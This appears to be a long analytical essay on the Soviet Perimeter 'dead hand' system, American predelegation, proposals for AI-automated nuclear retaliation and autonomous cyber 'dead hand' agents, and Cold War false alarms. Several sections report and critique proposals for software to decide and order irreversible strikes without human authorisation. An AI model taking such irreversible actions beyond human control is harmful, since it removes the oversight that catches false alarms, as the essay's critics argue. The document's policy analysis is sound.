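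Korobushin went further in December 1992, saying that Russia had a system that would launch all its remaining missiles even if every leader and command centre had been destroyed, and that nobody needed to push a button. When the interviewer asked whether an earthquake could trigger it, he said that it was switched off and would be activated only in a crisis.

Nine months later, Viktor Surikov, who had worked on missiles and related systems for more than 30 years, gave a different account. He said that he and his staff had designed the sensors meant to launch the command rockets if the leaders were dead or cut off. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) reports that the head of his institute and the party secretary in charge of the arms industry both approved the design. Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, chief of the General Staff from September 1984, rejected it, and the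 trigger "was never realized". Surikov added that Akhromeev had acted on the advice of Korobushin, the general who had described the trigger as a working system.

Either Surikov or Korobushin must have been wrong, or they were talking about different things. A third witness, General Andrian Danilevich, supported Surikov, saying the Soviet Union had explored automatic systems but stopped because they were too dangerous and unreliable. Several others agreed with Korobushin that the automatic trigger had been deployed for use in a crisis. Rijmenants (2010), summarising an interview with Kataev, says the centre could either fire the command rockets directly or remove a block and let the sensors trigger the launch.

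These interviews took place years after the events, and the records of Korobushin's and Surikov's interviews are summaries the researchers wrote from notes. A document from the time is therefore stronger evidence. In 1985 Oleg Belyakov, who headed the Central Committee's military industry department, complained that nobody had paid enough attention to a proposal for "a fully automated retaliatory strike system", which the leaders would switch on in a crisis, "with a notification to the adversary". Podvig published the passage in *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (Russian Nuclear Forces Project, 2006).

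Belyakov was in a good position to know what the Soviet Union had built, and he was still asking for full automation after the 1984 test. He probably would not have done so if Perimeter already provided it. His complaint doesn't rule out an automatic trigger being added later, but together with Surikov's and Danilevich's testimony, it is fairly strong evidence that there was none in 1985.

The American journalist David Hoffman reached a similar conclusion in his history of the end of the arms race. *The Dead Hand by David E Hoffman*, The Independent's review of the book, reports that Soviet leaders considered a computer that would order retaliation without human control, but dropped the idea and introduced Perimeter with "relatively junior duty officers" in underground bunkers. Yarynich had visited those bunkers in the early 1980s. He was also one of Thompson's main sources, so their two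 accounts are not independent.

Some of the disagreement is about what "automatic" means. Podvig wrote in 2006 that Blair had mixed up two features. Missiles could be launched without their crews, but this has little to do with whether a machine decided to launch them. By the definition used here, Perimeter automated most of the detection and nearly all of the execution, but a person probably still authorised the launch.

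Podvig is more cautious in his 2025 paper than in his earlier remarks. He concludes that the Soviet Union never operated its command system in a fully automatic mode, but that how much freedom the officers in the reserve post had to decide on a launch is unknown. They would have been underground, out of contact with everyone, and looking at instruments that showed the conditions for launch had been met. An officer could have refused, but he would have had few reasons to think the instruments were wrong.

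### Waiting out a doubtful warning

Thompson claimed that Perimeter was built to restrain the Soviet Union rather than the United States. Soviet leaders who saw missiles on a radar screen might think they had ten minutes to retaliate or die without retaliating, when the radar had actually picked up a flock of geese. If they trusted Perimeter, they could switch it on and wait, because somebody would avenge them if the attack was real and nothing would happen if it was a false alarm. Thompson thought the system had made everyone safer overall.

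Podvig's account of Soviet procedure supports part of this. After sending the preliminary command, the leaders were expected to wait for nuclear explosions before ordering a launch, and even then they could choose not to respond. A Soviet official told Podvig that the leaders might have let a single explosion pass, presumably as an accident. They also didn't need most of their weapons to survive. One Soviet document assumed that only about 15% of mobile launchers would survive an attack, and that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States.

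Other witnesses described plans to launch sooner. Korobushin said his main aim was to be able to launch as soon as sensors detected an attack. Satellites would see the American missiles about 30 minutes before impact, and radar would confirm their course about 14 minutes before. The leaders could then take ten minutes to decide, the order would reach the launch sites in 13 seconds, and the missiles needed about a minute to get ready. That left less than three minutes to spare. Surikov said the basic Soviet plan was to strike first in a crisis, because people who knew the system didn't believe it could survive an attack and respond effectively.

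If Korobushin and Surikov were right, Perimeter gave Soviet leaders an alternative to a hasty launch, but the leaders may not have trusted it enough to wait. Podvig, by contrast, thinks the Soviet Union could not have relied on early warning and needed a procedure for waiting whether or not Perimeter existed. Perimeter made that procedure more dependable, which is less than Thompson claims for it.

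The argument also supports automated retaliation less than it seems to. A leader can wait when he is confident that somebody or something will retaliate if he dies. Officers in a bunker with working command rockets can give him that confidence, so a machine that makes the decision adds little unless he expects the officers to refuse.

Waiting also carries a risk, because the leaders have to activate the system before they know whether the alarm is real. Activation removes one of the main barriers to a launch. Suppose a single bomb then went off by accident and cut the reserve post's link to Moscow. Leaders who were alive and in contact with Washington might have recognised the accident, but the officers in the bunker could not have asked them. Blair thought the risk of an accidental launch was impossible to know, but clearly higher in a crisis.

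### A deterrent that nobody announced

The Soviet government did not tell the United States, or even its own arms negotiators, about Perimeter. George Shultz, who was secretary of state when it went into service, learned of it only long afterwards. ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* reported that when Thompson described the system to James Woolsey, a former director of the CIA, Woolsey replied, "I hope to God the Soviets were more sensible than that."

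Perimeter could not deter American planners who had never heard of it, which is the same complaint Dr. Strangelove makes about the secret doomsday machine in Kubrick's film. Yarynich called the secrecy "utter stupidity" for this reason. It could even have been dangerous. If American leaders had wrongly come to believe that killing the Soviet leadership would prevent retaliation, the Soviet Union would have been withholding the information that could correct them.

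Thompson offers several explanations for why the Soviets kept Perimeter secret from the Americans. Soviet officials kept almost everything secret. They may also have feared that the Americans would find a way to disable or trick the system if they knew about it. And if its purpose was to calm Soviet leaders, the Americans did not need to know. His interviewer was not entirely convinced, and pointed out that the United States had publicised its missile defence programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative, as a deterrent.

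Announcing Perimeter might not have worked anyway. Podvig notes that the Soviet Union's 1982 promise not to use nuclear weapons first met with considerable scepticism. A claim about a hidden bunker and a fleet of radio rockets would have been at least as hard to check. At least one senior official, Belyakov, had seen the problem and proposed notifying the enemy, but the idea did not win enough support.

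Because Perimeter was secret, it could not have deterred an American attack during the 1980s. Thompson's claim about restraint could still be true, since it requires only that Soviet leaders knew about the system and trusted it.

### The American answers

The United States faced the same danger and dealt with it mostly by giving more people the means to order or carry out retaliation.

The most direct American answer was predelegation, which began under Eisenhower and gave commanders advance authority to launch nuclear weapons. Blair called it America's "own version of the doomsday machine", with less technology and more people holding authority to launch. The conditions for using that authority were much like Perimeter's, but a commander had to judge whether they had been met. Blair dated the arrangements from the 1950s to at least the mid-1980s and presumed they were still in force in 1993.

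Commanders on the ground could die in the same attack as the president, so from February 1961 until July 1990 the Air Force always had at least one command aircraft flying with a general on board, in an operation called Looking Glass. From the late 1960s, the crew could also launch land-based missiles by radio if the underground control centres had been destroyed. Thompson thought the effect was "not that different" from Perimeter's, except that the Americans made sure the Soviet Union knew about it. The general had wide discretion and a staff to advise him, whereas a junior officer in a Soviet bunker would have had a short list of conditions to check.

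The Emergency Rocket Communications System was the closest American counterpart to the Soviet command rockets. From the 1960s until 1991, the Air Force kept a few missiles that carried radio transmitters instead of warheads. A crew would record an order and launch the missile, which would broadcast the order to bombers, submarines and missile bases within range. The people who received the order still had to check that it was genuine and carry it out. A Soviet command rocket sent its signal straight to the missiles, so nobody at the receiving end could question it.

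Submarines made the problem less urgent, because a missile submarine that the enemy cannot find doesn't have to fire in the first hour of a war. Its crew can wait for an order from whoever has survived. Aircraft trailing very long antennas can relay that order to a submarine under water. The captain can't launch alone, because other officers have to authenticate the message and take part in the firing. The Soviet Union also had missile submarines, but Burr and Savranskaya report that its geography made them hard to deploy and that land-based missiles were cheaper. It therefore had more of its deterrent in places the Americans could target, and more reason to worry about getting an order through quickly.

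The American approach was riskier in one way, because predelegated authority existed every day in peacetime, while a Soviet reserve post could do nothing until the leadership had sent the preliminary command. Podvig stresses that Soviet control was highly centralised from the beginning. Its designers aimed to make an unauthorised launch about as likely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. In effect, the Soviet Union relied more on procedures and equipment, and less on trust in its generals, than the United States did. Blair wanted both countries to give up these arrangements, and he urged the United States to revoke any predelegation and take its missiles off alert.

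More recent American thinking has focused on keeping leaders in touch with one another rather than replacing them. Harvey (2019), a former Pentagon official, complains in *U.S. Nuclear Command and Control for the 21st Century* that the Cold War system treated a nuclear decision as a "multiple choice test" among major attack options. He wants much better conferencing, so that a president could consult allies and perhaps even the enemy.

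### Perimeter today

Russia kept Perimeter after the Soviet Union collapsed. Blair wrote in 1993 that it was still being modernised, and Thompson said in 2009 that it remained in place, though switched off and less central to Russian strategy than before. General Sergei Karakaev, the commander of Russia's missile forces, told the newspaper Komsomolskaya Pravda in 2011 that Perimeter was on combat duty. In 2018 Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of the same forces, told the military weekly Zvezda that it had been improved, but warned that an American first strike might leave few missiles for it to launch.

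These statements don't settle whether the system can now launch without a person. Officials who want to deter an attack benefit from saying that it works, but have little reason to explain how. Podvig thinks basic Russian procedures probably haven't changed much, because the country's geography hasn't. But since 2020, Russia's published nuclear doctrine has stated that the country may use nuclear weapons after receiving reliable data that ballistic missiles are on their way. Podvig reads this as allowing launch on warning, but cautions that its main purpose may be to make an attacker less certain.

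Perimeter was in the news again in the summer of 2025, during a quarrel on social media between President Trump and Dmitry Medvedev, a former Russian president and deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council. Trump had shortened his deadline for Russia to end the war in Ukraine, and Medvedev had called each new ultimatum a step towards war. Trump then mocked the "dead economies" of Russia and India and told Medvedev to watch his words. Medvedev replied on Telegram on 31 July that Trump should remember how dangerous the "Dead Hand" could be, adding that no such thing existed in nature.

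The next day Trump announced on Truth Social that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to "the appropriate regions" in case Medvedev's statements were more than words. He did not say where they were going, or whether they carried nuclear weapons or were only nuclear-powered. Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov played the announcement down, saying American submarines were always on duty. He added that everyone should be careful with nuclear rhetoric.

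Medvedev could joke about Perimeter as a threat without revealing anything about the system's condition. Forty years after the Soviet government chose to keep it secret, he could invoke its nickname while denying that it existed. Trump did not back down, at least in public, and responded by announcing submarine movements, though nobody outside the two governments could tell whether any submarine had changed course.

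## Who wants AI to retaliate automatically, and what do their critics answer?

The best-known call for an American counterpart to Perimeter comes from Adam Lowther, who has worked on nuclear strategy for the US government, and Curtis McGiffin, a retired Air Force colonel. In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, Lowther and McGiffin (2019) suggested that the United States might need an AI to detect a nuclear attack, choose the reply and order it. They returned to the idea five years later in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*. Both articles appeared in War on the Rocks, and neither describes a government programme to build such a system.

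In *Strangelove redux*, written for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Field (2019) summed up the first article as giving AI control over the launch button. This summary leaves out the president, who would approve the possible responses in advance.

### How short is the warning?

In the 1950s, Soviet bombers would have taken hours to reach the United States. Land-based missiles cut the warning time to about 30 minutes, and submarine-launched missiles to about 15. Lowther and McGiffin expect two newer kinds of weapon to shorten the warning time again. Hypersonic missiles fly at five times the speed of sound or faster, and some can manoeuvre in flight. Stealthy cruise missiles are slower, but they fly low and take winding routes, so radar may not detect them until late. One Russian firm sells a cruise missile launcher that looks like a shipping container. A few such missiles could knock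 out parts of the command system before the main attack arrived.

Their most striking figure, six minutes, comes from Rich Moore, an engineer at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, who gave it as the possible time between the launch of a hypersonic cruise missile and its impact. Later in the article, they use six minutes as the most time a president might have to decide, although detecting the missile and sending an order would use up some of it. At Mach 5, roughly a mile a second, the missile would cover about 350 miles in six minutes, so it would have to come from a submarine, ship or aircraft fairly near the American coast.

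From there it could hit Washington before the president had decided anything. It could not destroy America's land-based missiles as quickly, because their silos are far inland, in and around Montana, North Dakota and Wyoming, and even the nearest are more than ten minutes from the sea at that speed. The six-minute warning therefore mainly endangers the leaders, and a state can protect itself against losing them without launching anything faster.

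Automation also saves less time than it seems to. Suppose it takes three minutes to detect and confirm an attack and another five to send the order and get the missiles out of their silos. If the incoming missiles take 30 minutes to arrive, that leaves 22 minutes for the decision, and if they take 15, it leaves seven. If they take six, even a machine that decided instantly would be two minutes late. Faster detection would help, but it would also give a president more time to decide.

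Luke O'Brien, an analyst of weapons of mass destruction, disputes in *Whither Skynet?* (2019) that the new weapons have changed much. He points out that Russia's Avangard, a hypersonic glider launched by a ballistic missile, is slower over a long distance than an ordinary ballistic missile, so it would give the US president more warning. The president might not know where each glider would land, but would probably know how many were coming. The Poseidon drone can attack ports and coastal cities, but it can't reach the headquarters of the US nuclear forces in Nebraska. O'Brien thinks Russia built these weapons to get past American missile defences, as President Putin has said.

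He is less reassuring about cruise missiles fired from submarines. He accepts that they are hard to detect and could threaten Washington, but replies that this has been true for decades, and that the Soviet Union had potentially dozens of submarines to fire them. A threat that old can still be serious, but his reply does show that the United States has long lived with it without a dead hand, relying on leaders dispersed among several fixed and mobile locations.

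Other opponents of automation agree with Lowther and McGiffin that the decision window has shrunk. Reader Supported News' *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes* accepts this and notes that commanders could call back the human pilots of the slow bombers used early in the Cold War. Nobody can call back a ballistic missile, so shorter flight times have reduced the chance to correct a mistake as well as the time to respond. A machine that launches within seconds would reduce that chance further.

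### What the machine would decide

In the 2019 proposal, the president decides in advance how to respond to each kind of attack. The AI detects an attack, selects the approved response that fits it, and directs the forces to carry it out. Lowther and McGiffin say this would go well beyond Perimeter because the machine would choose the response based on its own assessment of the attack.

They admit that such a system would be hard to build. A program that plays the board game Go can improve by playing repeatedly, but nobody can fight a series of nuclear wars to train an AI. They therefore think a narrow system that does limited analysis would be easier to design than a general one that learns. They also concede that AI fails often and that every option is risky.

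Under the 2024 article's proposal, a new president would go through a set of possible attacks with advisers soon after the election and choose a reply to each. Staff would then enter the choices into the system. Lowther and McGiffin see this as an improvement in itself, because at present a president might have less than ten minutes to choose and would never have practised.

The system would have two modes. In manual mode, it would process warning data faster and show the president the reply that best matched his or her earlier choice, but the president would still decide. In automatic mode, it would detect incoming weapons, find the closest matching reply on the list and authorise it. During a crisis, the president could switch from manual to automatic and tell the enemy so. Oleg Belyakov wanted much the same for the Soviet Union in 1985.

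Lowther and McGiffin write that their approach "avoids giving artificial intelligence decision-making authority". This is true of manual mode, but in automatic mode software determines whether an attack is under way and which of the listed attacks it resembles, then orders one of the replies a person chose in advance. That is automated retaliation by any ordinary definition. The 2024 text describes the human role more fully than the 2019 text but leaves the machine's role in automatic mode much the same.

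Automatic mode responds to incoming weapons, whereas the Soviet Perimeter system was supposed to wait for nuclear explosions. Automatic mode would therefore combine an automated decision with launch on warning, and act on weaker evidence than Perimeter required.

The switch is also poorly suited to the danger that the articles describe. If a surprise attack came without a crisis beforehand, the system would be in manual mode unless the president left it on automatic every day.

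A list of replies drawn up in peacetime may also lack the right one. Suppose Russia, China and North Korea could attack alone or in any combination, which gives seven possibilities. If each attack could be small, medium or large, and aimed at cities, missile fields or leaders, the president would have to choose 63 replies in advance, not counting any for an attack from an unknown source. The 1968 plan, which would have struck both the Soviet Union and China, shows how badly a prepared reply can fit. An enemy that stole the list could also look for the attack with the mildest reply.

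As a safeguard, the 2024 article requires several algorithms of different designs to agree before data moves forward. If they disagree, a person has to step in. But after a successful attack on the leadership, no one may be left to do so, and the system must then either do nothing or go ahead despite the disagreement. If the leaders are alive, they have less time to decide the doubtful cases because the algorithms have already used some of it.

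### Surviving the attack instead of beating it

Lowther and McGiffin considered three alternatives in 2019. The United States could build forces able to absorb a first strike and then retaliate. It could plan to strike first if intelligence showed that an attack was imminent. Or it could station missiles close to Russia and China, giving both countries as little warning as the United States has, which might persuade them to agree to a treaty. They credit the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles to this kind of pressure.

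They did not think any of these was easy. They thought striking first would go against American values, though it might be better than letting the country be destroyed. (It would also mean starting a nuclear war based on intelligence about what an enemy was about to do, which is harder to verify than a missile in flight.) A treaty would fail if a single nuclear power, such as China, refused to join. Even so, they did not insist on AI, and wrote that their main concern was that existing plans took too little account of shrinking decision time.

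They objected to absorbing an attack because many Americans would die, possibly including the leaders, and the surviving weapons and communications would be in poor condition. They also thought it would require radically changing a modernisation programme that already cost $494 billion over ten years, for example by putting land-based missiles on roads and railways. But an automated reply would not save the people under the incoming missiles either. At best, it would destroy some weapons the enemy had not yet fired.

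The critics' best answer to the demand for speed is that the United States always has missile submarines at sea, as O'Brien notes. They would survive an attack on Washington or the silos and could retaliate hours or days later. By the earlier calculation, an attacker with little to gain and a great deal to lose would be deterred if it expected even a small chance of retaliation. Lowther and McGiffin do not explain in either article why the submarines would not provide that chance.

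This answer depends on submarines staying hidden. Pranay Vaddi, the former White House official, is less worried about this than Chris McGuire, the former State Department specialist. But even Vaddi told ChinaTalk that a 10% rise in the risk to submarines might change how the United States deploys its nuclear forces. If that happened, the country would need other weapons that could survive an attack, and automation cannot supply them.

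A submarine captain still needs an order, and a decapitation strike might prevent anyone from sending one. O'Brien lists several remedies:

- Mobile command posts and duplicate communications would give an attacker more to destroy.
- The next Air Force One could refuel in mid-air, as earlier versions could, giving the president extra hours in a fairly safe place.
- Submarines could carry a "letter of last resort". British prime ministers write such letters by hand, telling submarine commanders what to do if the government no longer exists.

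With a letter of last resort, as with Lowther and McGiffin's list, a leader makes the choice before the war. But the captain has to establish that the country is gone, and can take days to do it. As with predelegation, the crew must be able to fire without help from higher command, a risk the other two remedies avoid. None of these remedies gives a president more time to save the silo missiles, so they address the fear of losing the leaders better than the fear of losing the weapons.

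McGuire supports using AI widely in warning and detection, but he thinks removing the human decision to retaliate would add substantial risk for minimal benefit, because the United States has planned so thoroughly for a decapitation strike. He accepts that the president would face "a very stressful few minutes".

### The value of hesitation

O'Brien sees a use for AI in analysing intelligence. His example is the *Aleksandrovsk*, a Soviet cargo ship that American intelligence photographed in 1962 loading at a naval base known to store nuclear warheads, and later unloading in Cuba. Analysts did not connect the pictures until January 1963, after the missile crisis had ended. During the crisis, American commanders were planning to bomb and invade Cuba without knowing what the ship had delivered. Software that connected such evidence quickly would have been invaluable, and it would have left the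 decision with the president.

O'Brien objects to automated launch because the system might have to act on unreliable data. Unlike in Go, where both players can see every stone on the board, an enemy in a nuclear crisis has every reason to feed false data to the sensors. Even a conventional war could destroy the satellites and networks that supply true data. A system that treats missing data as a sign of attack might launch because of an ordinary failure, while one that ignores missing data might fail to respond to the decapitation strike it was built for. O'Brien doubts that a computer would handle this ambiguity better than people, who would also struggle with it.

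The political scientist Nathan Orlando makes a broader case for human judgement in "Salvific User Error", an article in *Survival 68.2* (April–May 2026), the journal of the International Institute for Strategic Studies. According to a summary by RTVI, a Russian-language news outlet, Orlando argues that human imperfections such as doubt, fear and caution help keep deterrence stable. He follows Schelling and another early nuclear strategist, Bernard Brodie, in treating time, communication and the ability to reconsider as essential to deterrence, and automation reduces all three.

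One of his examples is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who received a report in 1983 that five American missiles were coming. Petrov judged the report false because a real first strike would have involved far more missiles. He looked beyond the sensor data and considered what an attacker would be trying to achieve. A programmer could write a rule for a machine to treat reports of small attacks as suspect, but would first have to think of the case. An enemy who knew the rule could also launch a small attack without setting off the machine.

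Orlando thinks Petrov's superiors would almost certainly have ordered a launch if he had reported the missiles. This is hard to reconcile with Podvig's account, in which Soviet leaders expected to wait for nuclear explosions. Petrov still caught an error that a machine had missed, but this does not prove that he alone prevented a war. False alarms that ended well also cannot show how often people would dismiss a real attack.

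Some of Orlando's evidence about AI is also weak. He cites computers' trouble with CAPTCHAs (the puzzles websites use to block automated visitors) and ChatGPT-4's failure to explain its reasoning. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and its failings are poor evidence of how systems a government might build now would perform. His broader worry that AI handles unfamiliar situations badly is harder to dismiss, because no system could have encountered a real nuclear attack.

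Orlando would let AI analyse intelligence and improve the reliability of nuclear systems, but not decide to launch. Yet he expects that competing nuclear powers may eventually let it decide, and doubts that anyone could guarantee compliance with a ban. He also concedes that attackers are less likely to attack if they suspect that retaliation might be automatic and free of human conscience. He compares this to the "madman theory", the idea that a leader can gain from seeming irrational enough to carry out a terrible threat.

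Lowther and McGiffin could cite this concession, but it supports pretending to have an automated system as much as it supports building one. Orlando still concludes that handing launch decisions to AI would not make nuclear states any safer and would expose everyone to catastrophic risk.

### Who has the most reason to automate?

McGuire thinks Russia has more reason than the United States to automate retaliation. He told ChinaTalk that Russian leaders adopted a dead hand because they didn't trust their own people to use the weapons and because their military is less professional, not because they saw a great strategic advantage in it. American leaders are confident that their crews will obey a valid order, so automating the chain of command would gain them much less.

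Soviet history only partly supports this. Soviet leaders' distrust of their subordinates seems to have led them to automate the execution of an order more readily than the decision to give one. A leader who distrusts his officers may also distrust the engineers who would write and maintain the software.

McGuire's reasoning could apply even more strongly to a small nuclear state with a single ruler and few weapons. North Korea's 2022 law on nuclear forces calls for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an attack endangers the command system. "Automatic" may well mean that officers would follow a plan made in advance, as under predelegation, so the law is not evidence that North Korea has a machine to carry out the strike.

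US officials are more interested in other uses of AI. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who study military AI, told War on the Rocks in June 2026 that the Pentagon was concentrating on AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. They said it had used AI in recent operations against Iran, mostly for intelligence and planning. In nuclear command and control, they mentioned work on cybersecurity. Shanahan, the retired general, sees a growing international consensus that launch decisions should stay with human leaders. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that researchers fixate on AI launching nuclear weapons and neglect more realistic threats.

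### Striking back in cyberspace

Governments may be more willing to automate retaliation with cyberattacks, which need not kill anyone. The best-known example is MonsterMind, a US National Security Agency (NSA) programme that Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, described to Wired in 2014.

Schneier on Security's *New Snowden Interview in Wired* (2014) reprints a Wired passage about MonsterMind, NSA software that would look for patterns of internet traffic indicating a foreign cyberattack and block the attack from entering the country. Similar programs had done this for decades, but MonsterMind would also fire back, with no human involved. The Christian Science Monitor's *NSA planned automated cyberwarfare program* described it as a planned program and warned that it could start a war by accident. These reports all rely on Snowden's account, so MonsterMind is best regarded as a reported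 plan. They do not establish that the NSA ever used it to strike back.

Like Perimeter, MonsterMind was secret, so it could not deter attackers who did not know about it. Foreign hackers might have learned to expect a counterattack, though, after suffering a few.

Snowden's main objection was that a machine could easily hit the wrong target. In the passage quoted in Statewatch's *James Bamford interviews Edward Snowden*, he explained that attackers often route their traffic through computers in innocent third countries and can disguise where an attack comes from. Satellites can usually detect where a ballistic missile was launched, but the victim of a cyberattack may see only the last computer in a chain, perhaps one in a hospital whose staff don't know it is being used. A third state could exploit this by attacking one rival through another rival's network, so that automated retaliation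 starts a fight between them.

Errors would also add up faster in cyber retaliation than in nuclear retaliation. A nuclear system might wait decades for a missile attack, but networks are attacked constantly. If software responded to 1,000 attacks a year and identified the source correctly 99% of the time, it would still hit the wrong party about ten times a year. The constant attacks would at least give engineers real examples to learn from, which nuclear planners lack.

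Critics also object on legal grounds. *Monstermind or the Doomsday Machine?*, a post on the international politics blog Duck of Minerva, argues that US doctrine requires a commander to select a military target and a military lawyer to review it. A machine that strikes back by itself bypasses both. The post adds that there is no good reason to skip human review when the software can already block the attack. This is a strong point because a country that has stopped a cyberattack has time to find out who was responsible, unlike a country under nuclear attack, which can't simply block the missiles.

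More recently, Dubber and Lazar (2025) considered AI that could plan and carry out a whole cyber operation. In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, they examined the seven stages of a typical attack, from gathering information about the target to doing the damage. They concluded that AI tools could already perform every stage except the last almost independently. The tools were weakest at deciding what to do inside the target's network, and they still had to be combined into one reliable system. Dubber and Lazar knew of no public evidence that anyone had deployed a fully autonomous agent of this kind.

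Dubber and Lazar think a state might use an AI agent as a "cyber dead hand". If an attack killed the state's leaders or cut the country off from cyberspace, the agent would retaliate without human input, probably against electricity, fuel or water supplies. They expect this to appeal most to smaller powers that can't afford nuclear weapons.

A cyber dead hand would probably deter less well than a nuclear one, because it would do less damage. In the earlier example, a state that stood to gain 10 or lose 990 by attacking would be deterred if the chance of retaliation was above 1%. If it could lose only 40, the chance would have to be above 20%. The threat would also be hard to prove, because a state that revealed how it would break into an enemy's power grid would show the enemy what to repair.

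Automated retaliation is slower than it seems. Software can send a command in milliseconds, but someone first has to find a way into the target's network and install the means to damage it. To retaliate immediately, a state would have to do this in peacetime, and the other side, if it discovered the intrusion, could reasonably mistake it for preparation for an attack.

A cyber dead hand also has to work after its owner loses contact with the outside world, so the agent would need to be running already on computers abroad. If a damaged cable or a large network failure cut the country off, the agent could mistake the silence for an attack, and its owner could not call it back. Dubber and Lazar nevertheless expect competition to push states to field such agents as soon as they can, even before fully testing them.

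## How often would such a system retaliate by mistake?

Nobody has run a fully automated nuclear force, so there is no record of mistakes to count. The closest evidence comes from Cold War early-warning systems, which several times reported attacks that were not happening. People caught each error before anyone launched. How often a machine would fire by mistake depends on how many false reports it received and what share of them it rejected. There is decent evidence about the number of false reports, but very little about how well a machine would reject them.

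### Launching before the warheads land

The United States and the Soviet Union both prepared to launch their missiles on warning, before an attack could destroy them in their silos. This ability was also a useful threat, because an enemy that might hit empty silos has less reason to attack.

If a submarine fires the missiles, there is less warning than the usual half-hour or so. Early one morning, the Pentagon called Colonel William Odom, who worked for President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, with a false alarm about a missile launched from a submarine off Oregon. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* quotes him as wondering "how to use the remaining four or five minutes".

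With both launch on warning and a dead hand, a state prepares its reply in advance and relies on instruments to detect an attack, and nobody can call the missiles back. But under launch on warning, the leaders are still alive and can doubt what the instruments show. A dead hand that waits for nuclear explosions operates without such leaders, but it has much better evidence of an attack and no deadline for launching.

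A dead hand that waited for explosions would not have fired in any of the false alarms below. In each one, radars, satellites or computers showed missiles in flight, but no bomb exploded.

The system could still make other mistakes. It might take a meteor for a nuclear explosion. The meteor that exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in 2013 produced a bright flash and a strong pressure wave, though no radioactivity. Even if the explosion were nuclear, the system could not determine from the explosion alone who was responsible. One of the country's own bombs might have gone off by accident, or terrorists might have set one off.

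### False alarms from 1960 to 1995

On 5 October 1960, a new radar at Thule in Greenland reported dozens of Soviet missiles to NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command. NORAD went to its highest alert level, according to Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip*. The radar had picked up the Moon rising over Norway. An echo from the Moon takes about two and a half seconds to come back, roughly 80 times as long as one from a missile 3,000 miles away, and the designers had not prepared the system for it. Khrushchev was in New York for a United Nations meeting, which made an attack hard to believe.

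On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a large Soviet attack because a technician had mistakenly put a training tape into a NORAD computer, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*. *False Alarm*, a memorandum to the president, describes how the computer automatically passed the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain, as its designers intended.

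Ten fighter aircraft took off, bomber crews boarded their planes, and the president's airborne command post took off without him. The Union of Concerned Scientists says missile crews went on the highest alert, but Gulf News, citing the New York Times, reports a low-level alert at the missile bases.

The alarm lasted about six minutes. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* explains that satellites should have seen the missiles launch and radars should have seen any already close, but neither showed an attack. Relations with the Soviet Union were also fairly calm, so officers had doubted the warning from the beginning.

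The next year a faulty computer chip caused a series of false warnings. In the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Defense Secretary Harold Brown told Carter that the same component at NORAD had produced three in two weeks. The first lasted six seconds, and nobody acted on it. The second, on 3 June, lasted about 30 minutes, and bomber crews again went to their aircraft. This time the number of missiles on the screens kept changing at random, which did not fit any plausible attack. Engineers then changed the software to recognise the fault, but it did not immediately identify a similar error three days later.

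Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater published their findings in *Report on Recent False Alerts* (1980). They counted 147 false alarms of a possible missile attack in 18 months, or about eight a month, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Those ICBM false alarms?* Four of these, or between two and three a year, led to preliminary action to protect American nuclear forces.

These incidents may not have come close to causing a war. According to a commentary in Warrior Maven, a defence publication, people have greatly exaggerated the danger. It cites the senators' finding that officials had never convened a Missile Attack Conference, the most serious of the emergency calls used to assess a warning. In a memo quoted by Time, Brown accepted that automated warning systems would sometimes mislead, but saw "no chance" of anyone taking an irreversible step based on ambiguous computer data.

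Brown could say this because people stood between the computers and the weapons, so his argument doesn't apply to a system that removes them. Marshall Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, had less confidence even in the people, and was disturbed by what he called "complacency" about false alerts.

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet officer Petrov was on duty at a warning centre outside Moscow when satellites reported five American missiles. He doubted the report. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had set off the satellites' sensors. Relations were far worse than in 1979, because Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, killing 269 people.

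Petrov did not report the alarm as an attack. He thought five missiles were too few for a first strike, he distrusted the new satellite system, and the radars showed nothing. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, rightly calls his decision risky. The radars could not have detected real missiles until several minutes later, so the lack of a radar signal was weak evidence at that point.

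On 25 January 1995, Russian radar operators saw a large rocket rising from the Norwegian coast. It carried instruments to study the northern lights. Norway had warned Russia about the launch, but the message had not reached the radar crew. The rocket looked rather like a missile from an American submarine. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear suitcase for the first time. The operators soon saw that the rocket was not heading for Russia, and some specialists doubt that anyone in Moscow came close to ordering a launch.

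A machine could have rejected the alarms caused by the training tape and the faulty chip with a simple rule requiring satellites and radars to agree, provided that the fault did not affect the rule itself. A rule that takes account of context, such as Khrushchev's travel plans, is harder to write. In 1995 there really was a rocket, and the Russians needed a few minutes to see where it was going. A machine designed to retaliate quickly might not have waited that long.

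### The VRYAN programme

False warnings can also come from sources other than sensors. In the early 1980s, the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, feared a surprise nuclear attack by the West. It called such an attack RYaN, an abbreviation that the National Security Archive translates as "nuclear missile attack". The variant VRYAN adds the Russian word for "sudden".

KGB officers abroad had orders to report possible preparations for war, such as lights burning late in government offices or an unusual drive for blood donors. Some did not believe an attack was coming but sent the reports as ordered. Their superiors then read the reports as evidence that Moscow had been right to worry.

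The KGB also had a computer model of the danger. An American intelligence review from 1990, declassified in 2015, describes a program that weighed tens of thousands of military, economic and political facts and expressed Soviet strength as a percentage of American strength. Its users reportedly thought the Soviet Union was reasonably safe at 60% or more. By 1984 the figure had fallen to about 45%.

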